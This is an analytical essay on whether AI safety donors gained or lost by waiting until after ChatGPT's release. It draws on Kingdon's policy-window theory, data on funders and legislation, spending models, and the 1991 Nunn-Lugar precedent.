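# The AI policy window after ChatGPT and what it did for donors' opportunities

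## Policy windows and the state of AI safety funding when ChatGPT appeared

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of its funding has come from donations, mainly from a few very rich people. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a browser could use. Governments that had treated AI as a specialist subject began to hold hearings, draft bills and set up institutes to test AI systems. This surge in government activity lasted through 2023 and most of 2024.

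The episode bears on when donors should give. Early money pays for people and ideas while both are scarce, but donors who wait can grow their money and learn more before choosing. If political attention arrives suddenly, waiting might look wise because a dollar that could have done little in 2019 may do a lot in 2023. It might also look foolish, because by 2023 it is too late to train the people and write the proposals that politicians want. The relevant case is the waiting donor, who could have given to AI safety before ChatGPT but instead saved the money, invested it or gave it elsewhere.

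### How policy windows work

Much of the scholarship on sudden political openings goes back to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon studied how issues reach the top of the US federal government's agenda and described three largely independent streams of activity. The first is problems, the many conditions that could get officials' attention, though most don't. The second is proposals, which officials, academics and advocates draft and revise whether or not anybody in power has asked for them. The third is politics, which covers the public mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from interest groups.

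Major change needs attention, a ready proposal and political will at the same time. Kingdon calls the limited period when they can coincide a "policy window", during which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. Someone usually has to bring the three together. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these "policy entrepreneurs" as people who put a great deal of time, energy and resources into changing the agenda. They do this by showing officials that a favoured solution answers a problem already under discussion.

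The most important point for donors is that attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, while a workable proposal for major change can take years or decades to mature. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, quotes Kingdon as saying that once the window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch." By then, the proposal must already have gone through a long round of airing, objection and revision. This work is partly technical and partly what Kingdon called softening up, which means getting the people who would have to accept an idea used to hearing it. Advocates therefore prepare their solutions first, wait with them in and around government, and attach one to a suitable problem when it comes along.

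Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that such openings are numerous, but that most end too soon for advocates to use them.

If Kingdon is right, a great deal depends on the research, trained people, institutions and relationships that somebody funds before a policy window opens. But Cairney collects several exceptions from three decades of later studies, and these offer some hope to donors who arrive late. A government can import a proposal that another country has already debated, and so skip much of the work of getting people at home used to the idea. In a small city or region, one determined person can sometimes move all three streams, whereas Kingdon's federal entrepreneurs mostly had to wait for a window to open. In a deep crisis, policymakers may drop the usual tests of feasibility altogether.

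In another of Cairney's cases, UK policymakers enthusiastically embraced "prevention" in public services but barely discussed how they would deliver it. A policy window can lead a government to adopt a broad idea with very little detail, and a government that has committed to "AI safety" in general has not yet committed to much.

The framework also warrants some caution. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite Kingdon's book or later chapters on the theory, and their coders judged that only 334 of them applied it. Critics complain that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. A framework this loose can describe almost any outcome after the fact. It is useful for the AI case because it implies one testable prediction, that proposals with no history before November 2022 should have fared badly.

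### Who paid for AI safety before ChatGPT

Spending on AI safety was small in the years before ChatGPT. Estimates of yearly spending run from about $9 million for 2017 to about $40 million for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the 2020 figure between $10 million and $50 million. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about what counts as AI safety, but even $50 million is tiny compared with what AI companies were raising.

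Most of the money came from very few funders. The largest was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which recommends grants mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its median AI safety grant was around $250,000, but some were far larger, such as the $11 million over five years it gave in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, started making grants in 2019. It has given roughly $53 million to AI safety, but about $30 million of that came in 2023, so it gave at most $23 million before then. The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, typically $25,000, often to individuals. It was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of its income in 2022.

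Cryptocurrency also brought some large, irregular gifts. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest research groups. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which does advocacy as well as grantmaking, received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million, more than ten times the highest of the annual estimates above. Tallies of the field's spending tend to leave this gift out, which is reasonable because receiving money is not the same as spending it on work. Still, the gift gave one organisation potential resources on a different scale from everyone else's as the ChatGPT period began.

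In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy began working on the subject in 2015, when few other philanthropists were involved, and concentrated on academic research, institutions that could investigate possible policies, and training people. Lobbying does not appear among those early priorities, they say because nobody knew what to lobby for. They quote Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance programme, wondering in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm is called sign uncertainty, and it is a respectable reason for funding researchers before lobbyists. It also meant that in 2022 the field's biggest funder had paid for much more capacity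 to study policy than to get it passed.

US tax law has a similar effect. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in exchange the law limits how much the charity may lobby and forbids it to campaign for candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation is an advocacy group that may lobby without that limit, but its donors get no deduction. So "501(c)(3) money" can support a research institute or a fellowship for years, while a serious campaign to pass a bill soon needs "501(c)(4) money". A donor who is waiting to give has to consider this early, because someone who saved inside a charitable foundation has already taken the deduction and cannot later use the savings for unlimited lobbying.

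Another funder, the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022 and was gone before the year ended. Financed by the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, it had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August, close to what the whole field had spent in a year not long before. The larger grants followed the familiar pattern, with $5 million going to the research organisation Ought to build a research tool and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for theoretical work. Many people expected far more to come. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, an analysis of the money available to the effective altruism movement, from which most of these donors came, cites a Forbes estimate that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion in mid-2022. It also reports that the FTX Foundation had given out $160 million by September, and includes a guess that 50% to 80% of the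 grants went to causes concerned with the long-run future.

FTX, the exchange behind the fortune, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out. The field therefore lost its second major source of money in the same month that politicians began to pay attention, which complicates any comparison of what a donated dollar was worth before and after.

### What governments did, 2022 to 2024

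Governments had begun to regulate AI before ChatGPT appeared. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, call China an often overlooked first mover. It adopted rules for online recommendation systems in 2021 and for AI-generated deepfakes in 2022. The European Union had spent years preparing its AI Act, a general law that sorts uses of AI by risk. The White House had just published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, voluntary guidelines on fairness and accountability in automated decisions.

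Christodorescu and colleagues describe policymakers in Washington shifting their attention from harms in how people use AI, such as unfair decisions, to risks that emerge from what the models can do. AI safety donors had been funding research on those risks since 2015.

Most of the events in this outline come from the policy timelines in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*, a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

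- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **10 January 2023:** China's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media take effect.
- **24 April 2023:** The UK government announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT.
- **20 June 2023:** Members of the US Congress propose a National AI Commission to draft a regulatory framework.
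- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **15 August 2023:** China's measures on generative AI take effect, in a softer form than the draft.
- **October 2023:** The G7 group of rich democracies publishes a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
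- **1 November 2023:** The UK opens an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the US and China, endorse a declaration on AI risk.
- **2 November 2023:** The UK announces its AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.
- **9 December 2023:** EU negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act.
- **May 2024:** Colorado enacts a law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing.
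- **21 May 2024:** Governments meet in Seoul for a second AI summit.
- **Summer 2024:** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for the risks of generative AI.
- **29 September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of the most advanced models.
- **14 November 2024:** The EU's AI Office issues the first draft of a code of practice for general-purpose AI.
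- **November 2024:** The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.

### How far attention rose

Measures taken the same way before and after ChatGPT appeared are better evidence of change than a list of events, which can make any two years look busy. One survey of politicians happens to provide them. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships the same questions in the spring of 2022 and again in May and June 2023. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew a fresh random sample each time from places with more than 1,000 residents, and got 524 complete responses in the first wave and 504 in the second.

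Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support grew more among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, than among Democrats, from 75% to 84%. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. In 2023, those shares were 22% and 55%.

Because the two waves questioned different people, some of the change could come from who answered. But the obvious difference between the samples, that the 2023 one was slightly more Republican, should have lowered support for regulation. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences during that year. GPT-4, Google's Bard and several image generators were also released between the waves. Which product caused the change hardly matters to a donor, who needs to know whether politicians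 became more receptive.

Two details fit Kingdon's picture fairly well. First, the policies with the broadest support included stricter data privacy (80%) and retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%). A general requirement that AI systems be safe, robust and fair got 72%, but that is more a goal than a proposal. Second, across the two waves, more than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. They increasingly wanted action but had little idea what it should be. However, these were local officials, most of whom did not expect to decide anything about AI in the next few years, and members of Congress may have differed.

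Evidence on the general public supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. Hatz and colleagues reviewed the polls and report that concern about AI consistently outweighs excitement among Americans, that majorities favour regulation, and that worry about risks rose in the few surveys that repeated their questions. The public mood, in Kingdon's sense, is therefore favourable, but only weakly, since many people call themselves equally worried and excited when offered that option.

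Legislative records provide more concrete figures. In the table, the witness count comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of federal bills that became law in 2022 comes from a summary by the trade publication MeriTalk, and the other figures come from the 2024 edition of the AI Index.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress | 88 | 181 |
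| AI bills passed by the US Congress | 9 | 1 |
| AI bills proposed in US states | 61 | 150 |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 |
| US federal regulations that mention AI | 16 | 25 |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 80 countries | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| AI-related laws passed, 128 countries | 39 | 28 |

The most quoted figure, the doubling of federal AI bills from 2022 to 2023, overstates the surge. MeriTalk's summary gives 134 federal AI bills for 2021, so 2022 was a dip. Members of Congress also tend to introduce more bills in the first year of a two-year term, and both 2021 and 2023 were first years. The number of bills rose 35% between those two years, which is still substantial.

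Mentions of AI in legislatures were already climbing before ChatGPT appeared. Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) recorded an increase of nearly six and a half times between 2016 and 2022. A good part of the 2023 figure may be that trend continuing.

The increase in witnesses is harder to explain away. Their number rose sevenfold in one year and was still 102 in 2025. In the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024, 27% of witnesses came from industry, 25% from universities, and 33%, the largest share, from a residual category that includes non-profits and civil society groups. Committees looking for 131 people to explain AI in 2023 could only invite people who already knew something about it.

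Enacted laws did not at first rise with attention to AI. Congress passed one AI bill in 2023, and the worldwide total fell to 28. Even that total overstates the activity, because the index counts any law that contains the words "artificial intelligence", and only two of the 28 were mainly about AI. The 2025 edition, which covers a slightly different set of countries, lists 30 laws for 2023 and 40 for 2024, still below the 2022 record. Growth was much greater in the American states, where AI laws rose from 49 in 2023 to 131 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. MultiState.ai, which uses a different definition, counts 99 state laws for 2024 out of 634 bills in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025). By either count, states passed many AI laws while Congress mostly discussed the subject.

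Attention was already rising before November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards, and the supply of private money for AI safety had just shrunk. These conditions seemed good for someone with savings and no commitments. To judge whether they were, we need to know whether donors who had held money back found better opportunities in policy and advocacy than the ones they had passed up. We also need to know whether those opportunities existed only because other donors had already paid for the organisations that made them possible.

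## The case for having waited

A donor who set aside $1 million for AI safety in 2019, invested it, and gave it to policy work in mid-2023 would have had more money to give, a better idea of which policies would help, and more organisations to choose from than someone who gave $1 million in 2019. Politicians were also paying more attention to AI, which they had barely thought about in 2019. Better knowledge was probably the most valuable of these advantages, because in 2019 even specialists could not say which policies would do good.

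### Why early policy money was hard to aim

Muehlhauser described this uncertainty about whether an action would help or harm in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). His programme focused on "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His doubts went beyond regulation. Speeding up AI development, for instance, might increase economic growth and so make politics more cooperative, but it would also leave less time to work out how to manage the technology.

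A footnote to the essay puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the chance of doing nothing is only 40%, because there is also a 20% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm. The expected value becomes

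(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, yet it is worth half as much as before.

Open Philanthropy practised what it calls hits-based giving, which accepts many grants that achieve nothing for the sake of a few that achieve a great deal. But a grant that backfires is worse than one that does nothing, and the risk of backfiring can push an otherwise attractive grant below the funder's minimum return per dollar. In 2020, Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals.

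To estimate what waiting could be worth, suppose, with the same numbers, that the donor can hold the $1 million until it becomes clear whether the grant would do harm, and cancel it if so. The expected value goes back up to 40, and one time in five the donor still has the money to spend on something else. An investment growing at 7% a year takes about ten years to double, whereas the value of a grant can double as soon as the donor learns whether the policy would help or do harm. In practice, waiting never answers that question so clearly.

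In April 2023, donors who wanted to fund advocacy finally had some specific policies to support, when Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He wrote that much had changed since his earlier essay and that many people had been asking him for ideas. He now tentatively favoured licences for developing the most advanced models and for assembling large clusters of chips, independent safety testing, incident reporting, clearer liability for developers, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

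He had also changed his mind about "US boosting", his term for measures such as subsidies for American chip manufacturing and government money for AI research. A year earlier he had weakly supported such measures. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. A donor who had followed his earlier view and paid for a lobbying campaign in 2022 would have been promoting measures he now leaned against.

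Still, Muehlhauser warned that none of the 12 ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them could turn out to be harmful, and that none was detailed enough to implement immediately. So donors who had waited until 2023 had better guidance than donors in 2019, but it was still rough.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that catalogued the questions that the timing of donations depends on, borrows a distinction between exogenous and endogenous learning from Sjir Hoeijmakers of the charity Founders Pledge. Only exogenous learning is a reason to wait, because it happens whether or not a donor spends anything, as when scientists make progress or somebody else tries an idea. Endogenous learning happens because the donor pays for research or tries things out.

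Some of what people learned between 2020 and 2023 required no donor funding, because anyone could see what the new models could do. Some came from policy researchers whose salaries Open Philanthropy and others had paid. A single donor's decision to wait affected none of this. But if every donor had waited, much of the policy research would not have existed, so the argument for waiting is better advice for one donor than for the whole field.

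### More money, a better climate and more choice

Investment growth made a smaller difference. At 7% a year, $1 million invested at the start of 2019 would have grown to about $1.31 million by the end of 2022, which is a useful gain but hardly enough to justify passing up a good grant.

The biggest fortunes behind AI safety did not grow so steadily. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, cited the fall in the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company and the source of Moskovitz's wealth, as a reason to be choosier about grants. Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared. Anyone counting on it to fund AI safety later would have done far better if he had given it away sooner, setting aside whether the money was his to give.

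It is easier to believe that the political climate improved. The survey of local officials showed support for regulation rising among both Republicans and Democrats, and support also rose in both parties in the US Senate. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, lists some examples. The Republican senator Josh Hawley published principles for regulating AI in June 2023, a bipartisan group of four senators held nine "AI Insight Forums" late that year, and in April 2024 the Republican Mitt Romney and several colleagues released a framework for mitigating extreme AI risks. Advocates worried about catastrophe could now find senators in both parties who had raised the subject themselves.

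Late funding has worked in such a climate before. Muehlhauser's 2020 essay opens with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Once the danger was plain, in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing proliferation. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in early November, and by Nunn's account they built a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. However, the foundations were paying specialists at Harvard who could write a credible report within months, and nobody could have trained those specialists in 1991. The argument for giving early is largely that this kind of preparation has to happen beforehand.

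Finally, there were more organisations to fund. Open Philanthropy listed one grant for 2015 that was at least partly about AI governance and 17 for 2020, with recipients that included universities and Washington think tanks. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Karnofsky was saying that Open Philanthropy had so many competing requests that it would have to fund a lower percentage of them and give less to some projects it would once have supported generously. Projects that the largest funder would have paid for in 2021 now needed money from other donors. This should have improved those donors' marginal opportunity, meaning the best use of money still unfunded.

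### A model of how fast to spend

The researcher Michael Dickens tried to work out how much a donor should hold back when the important moment may come soon or may be years away, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021). "Timelines" are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, will arrive.

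The model treats all AI safety donors as one pool of capital. Once a decade, for two centuries, they decide how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. The model uses log-normal distributions for when AGI will arrive and how much research will make it safe, so the true figure for either could be many times the best guess. If donors have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives and they benefit from whatever capital is left. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing. The benefit from leftover capital grows with its logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less than the last.

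Spending early protects against AGI arriving early, while spending late buys more research in total and leaves more money at the end. The best balance depends on the median date for AGI, by which it is as likely as not to have arrived.

| Median date of AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |
| About 2050 | A peak of 3% a year |
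| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but even with AGI expected in a decade, the best rate never exceeds 5% a year. That seems to strongly support patience. On that view, donors whose timelines ChatGPT shortened would have had reason to spend faster, but only at a modest rate.

Dickens says his model is wrong and hopes only that it is wrong in ways that don't matter. One assumption that matters a great deal here is that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so a billion dollars saved until the last moment buys a billion dollars' worth of finished work. The dispute about the ChatGPT episode is over whether late money can do that. The model also leaves out politics, so it has no moments when a dollar suddenly buys more.

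The low spending rates also depend on assigning value to money left over after AGI. In an earlier version that gave this money no value, spending was much faster, in some cases using the entire budget at once. Dickens worried that this made the question trivial, since donors who can buy nothing but safety research will spend heavily on it. He says the more realistic version depends largely on what happens after AGI arrives. A donor who thinks survival matters vastly more than leftover capital should put more weight on the earlier version.

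In the discussion under the essay, a reader asked what would happen if the scarce resource were people rather than money. Dickens ran an example in which the field had 1% of the labour it would need, efforts to recruit and train more people returned 20% a year, and the median date was 2050. The best plan under the model was to do nothing except build capacity until 2050. Labour can't be stored, so saving it means training people who will train others, and that costs money now. Dickens also guessed it was more likely than not that donors focused on the long-run future were already spending too slowly. His model supports keeping a reserve, but he did not take it as a defence of what donors were doing in 2021.

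### Who actually waited

Few donors clearly chose to wait. The clearest example is the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations until the world needs them most. Hoeijmakers proposed it in January 2020 and launched it in October 2021 with *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Founders Pledge, which set it up, still offers it in 2026. But the fund is a poor test of timing in AI policy, because it opened only 13 months before ChatGPT and aims to benefit the long-run future in general.

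Open Philanthropy also held back some of its money, on a much larger scale. It had struggled since 2015 to find enough AI governance grants that met its standard, and it kept the money when it could not find them. It did so deliberately, but because of a rule about quality rather than a forecast that politicians would soon take an interest.

Open Philanthropy's better-known pause was a response to a shortage of money and had little to do with waiting for a better moment. In November 2022, after FTX collapsed, it stopped making most new commitments to "longtermist" causes, which are chosen for their effect on the long-run future and include AI safety. It still considered urgent requests. Karnofsky announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023, with a higher standard for new grants. The pause happened to cover the weeks when ChatGPT was becoming famous but, by luck, ended before the UK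 announced its taskforce or the White House secured its voluntary commitments.

Donors can look patient in their accounts without having chosen to wait. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more to AI safety in 2023 than in all its earlier years combined, but rising grants don't show that Tallinn had been holding back. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency gift in 2021 that was far more than it could sensibly have spent by November 2022, so it had money when the policy window opened without having needed a reason to wait.

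Other donors came late because they had not heard of AI safety, were not yet rich, or owned shares they could not sell. They may have found the same opportunities in 2023 as donors who chose to wait, but they had not passed up a grant in 2019. The good results of their 2023 gifts therefore do not show that passing one up was wise.

The case for having waited also has a selection problem. A fair estimate of the value of waiting has to include everyone who meant to give later and then didn't, but nobody keeps a list of those people. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, has spent much time asking rich people to give. He writes in *William MacAskill's Shortform* that almost none of those conversations led anywhere, even when the people said they were very excited.

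### Saving for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill has nevertheless become the most prominent advocate of waiting. He and Tom Davidson, a fellow researcher at the think tank Forethought, discussed the idea in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* in July 2026. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up research so much that, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it, a century of technological progress could happen in a few years. MacAskill argues that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during that period.

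He argues first that a donor who expects transformative AI should also expect certain investments to grow very fast, plausibly between 10 and 100 times, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. He also expects money to remain useful after AGI. Many of the important decisions would come during the explosion, and by then donors could hire AI systems in place of people. At present, a charity with a large new grant can grow only as fast as it can find and train staff. With capable AI workers, it could put a great deal of money into protection against biological weapons, for example, or into understanding how AI systems work. For a while, donors who adapted faster than big institutions would get far more than usual for their money.

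MacAskill and Davidson raise several objections to their own case. New money may crowd out existing money, a richer world may offer worse opportunities, and people who save for years may come to care about other things. To guard against changing their minds, donors could irrevocably hand their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. MacAskill worries that learning to give well may take real-world trial and error that no amount of AI labour can speed up. He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

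The sharpest reply came in August 2026 from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects and so has an interest in donors giving now. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. Forethought had shown the draft to a few people, but in late November 2026 the draft was still not on Forethought's list of MacAskill's articles, whose newest entry dated from June. The 5% is therefore Manifund's report of an unpublished estimate, which MacAskill may have changed since.

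MacAskill's 5% is about 1.5% a year if spread evenly over the roughly three and a half years between the exchange and the end of 2029, and Manifund's 30–50% is roughly 9–14% a year. The recommended rate in Dickens's model is 5% a year if the median AGI date is ten years away. So MacAskill would spend more slowly than that and Manifund a good deal faster, although both expect dramatic change sooner than most people did in 2021.

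Manifund's main argument is that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their fortunes will grow along with the waiting donor's. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, they will have $10 billion to give. But if other donors' potential giving has also grown tenfold, from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion, the $10 billion will be about 1% of the total.

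The arithmetic is right, but a donor's influence may not depend only on their share of the total. If AI labour creates many more useful things to fund, funding 1% of a much larger effort could achieve more than funding half of a small one. The argument also depends on people with AI fortunes giving their money away. MacAskill's experience with the rich suggests that many won't, which would leave less competition for anyone who waited and kept their promise to give.

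Manifund's argument about time is stronger. New organisations need years to find out what works, build internal trust and earn a reputation, and donors need practice at giving large sums. MacAskill partly agrees. He says the best use of money now will often be whatever helps a donor give more effectively later, and he would still fund good opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replies that this preparation looks much like ordinary grantmaking, and that there is plenty more to buy, such as influence over who leads the American government when the explosion comes.

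Manifund also objects that a world in which donors can hand their foundations to AI systems may be one where people have already lost control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues, more harshly, that by then either the disaster will have happened or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. In the forum post *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) traces the disagreement to what each side most wants to change. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some futures will be vastly better than others, so steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. On that view, it makes sense to save for the period when people choose among those futures. Someone who mainly fears an earlier catastrophe has much less reason to save.

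ChatGPT's release gives this argument some support, because it showed that political interest can arrive within months. A donor with uncommitted money could respond while others were still rebuilding their budgets. But no AI system in 2023 could staff an advocacy group, so donors still needed people who knew the subject and organisations that politicians trusted. MacAskill expects AI to remove this bottleneck. We cannot judge from this episode whether he is right, but it suggests that anyone who acts before then will depend on people and organisations that earlier donors funded.

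Two reasons for waiting also conflict. In the discussion under its reply, Manifund strengthened MacAskill's case by pointing to recent returns on investments such as Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, though it expects charitable giving to grow even more. A donor had to stay invested to collect those returns, but had to sell to use the policy window of 2023 and 2024.

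## The case that earlier grants made the window usable

A US senator who took up AI in the spring of 2023 needed a proposal that a lawyer could turn into a bill and people who could explain the technology. Money could not buy either quickly. A student who began a two-year master's degree in January 2023 would have finished at the end of 2024, when the surge of political interest was over. One who began in the autumn of 2020 would have finished in mid-2022, with a few months to find a job in Washington before ChatGPT came out.

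The strongest argument for giving early rests on the delay between funding work and being able to use it. Donors in 2023 could choose among researchers, think tanks and half-developed policies because other donors had been paying for them since about 2015. If so, a donor who waited until 2023 and gave well owed much of the result to those earlier donors.

### What the early grants bought

Trust probably takes longer to build than expertise. Congressional staff with a week to organise a hearing tend to call people whose advice has been useful before. An organisation founded in March 2023 could have hired excellent people and still been unknown to every relevant committee.

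The grants that Open Philanthropy listed in 2020 show how this kind of capacity grows. It funded the political scientist Allan Dafoe at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018. By 2020 it was funding GovAI, the research group Dafoe had founded at Oxford. In 2019 it also supported CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and in 2020 it supported scholarships.

The list has 37 grants, and Open Philanthropy roughly estimates that 22 of them went almost entirely to AI governance. Fourteen of those 22 date from 2020, so most of the governance grants, by number rather than dollars, were less than three years old when ChatGPT appeared. Some also went to institutions such as RAND, a research institute that had been advising the US government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy could benefit from a reputation that others had spent decades building. A donor arriving in 2023 could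 have tried the same thing, though it works only if the institution can find someone who knows the subject.

### Nunn-Lugar, 1991

The Soviet disarmament programme that Open Philanthropy cited in 2020 began with the Nunn-Lugar Act. According to Open Philanthropy, foundation-funded research reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar while the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Congress passed the act within months. The historian Benjamin Soskis collected the main accounts of the episode in a study for Open Philanthropy's website. His study, *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), starts the story much earlier.

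In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, launched a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War, which paid for research on arms control and for meetings between American and Soviet experts. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. By the autumn of 1991, Ash Carter's team at Harvard had written a detailed study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union collapsed. Carter recalled, "We had the study but not yet the audience of people in power."

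Nunn, meanwhile, was trying to pass something similar with Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Their proposal combined humanitarian aid with help securing the weapons. Other members of Congress attacked it as a handout to the Soviet Union. According to the most detailed chronology, Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November. Six days later David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter stayed behind to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and on 21 November he repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a plan worth $500 million. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. The Soviet Union collapsed two weeks later, as noted by NTI (2012), a security charity that Nunn later co-founded.

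The failed bill makes this better evidence than most stories about philanthropy. Soskis notes that some accounts treat it as a scientific control, because the same Congress rejected many of the same provisions and then accepted them less than two weeks later, after hearing the research. Several senators changed sides. But in the meantime Nunn had also found a respected Republican partner, and Soviet officials had come to Washington to ask for help. Lugar later credited the Russians' warnings more than he credited the American experts.

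The foundations did not give Nunn the idea either. He told a White House forum in 1995 that he had worried about nuclear security since touring American bases in Germany in 1975. Generals there assured him that everything was fine, but a guard slipped him a note asking him to come by the barracks, where he heard about guards on drugs. By 1991 his staff and Lugar's were already working on a plan like Carter's. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the Harvard report, but almost certainly not as fast.

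Even Nunn's independent interest had some connection to foundation money. In an interview with Russia Matters, he recalled that when the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev began in August 1991, he was at a conference in Budapest that he believed Carnegie had sponsored. Foundations had been introducing the main people involved to one another for years, so it is very hard to tell what would have happened without them.

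The case shows that research and relationships funded in advance can help turn a stalled proposal into law within a month. It also suggests that donors need not foresee the exact crisis. Carnegie set out in 1983 to prevent a war between two superpowers, and the people it supported proved useful when one of them collapsed. A single success cannot show how often this happens, though. For every Nunn-Lugar there may be many programmes whose experts waited 20 years and were never consulted, and foundations have little reason to write those up. Open Philanthropy said in a footnote that it was using the act only as an example of technology governance having a large effect.

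Foundations also tend to tell a simpler story than historians do. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) says the task force's report "led to the development" of the act. A case study by Scott Kohler, which Soskis quotes, calls it "a gross oversimplification" to draw a straight line from the grants to the law.

### Did Open Philanthropy's grants speed things up?

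Open Philanthropy's chief executive made a similar claim about AI in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Berger wrote that the amount of public interest had surprised Open Philanthropy but the technology had not. Many of its grantees had been working on AI risk for years and were "well-prepared" when the policy debate arrived. Berger thought that without Open Philanthropy's efforts, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act".

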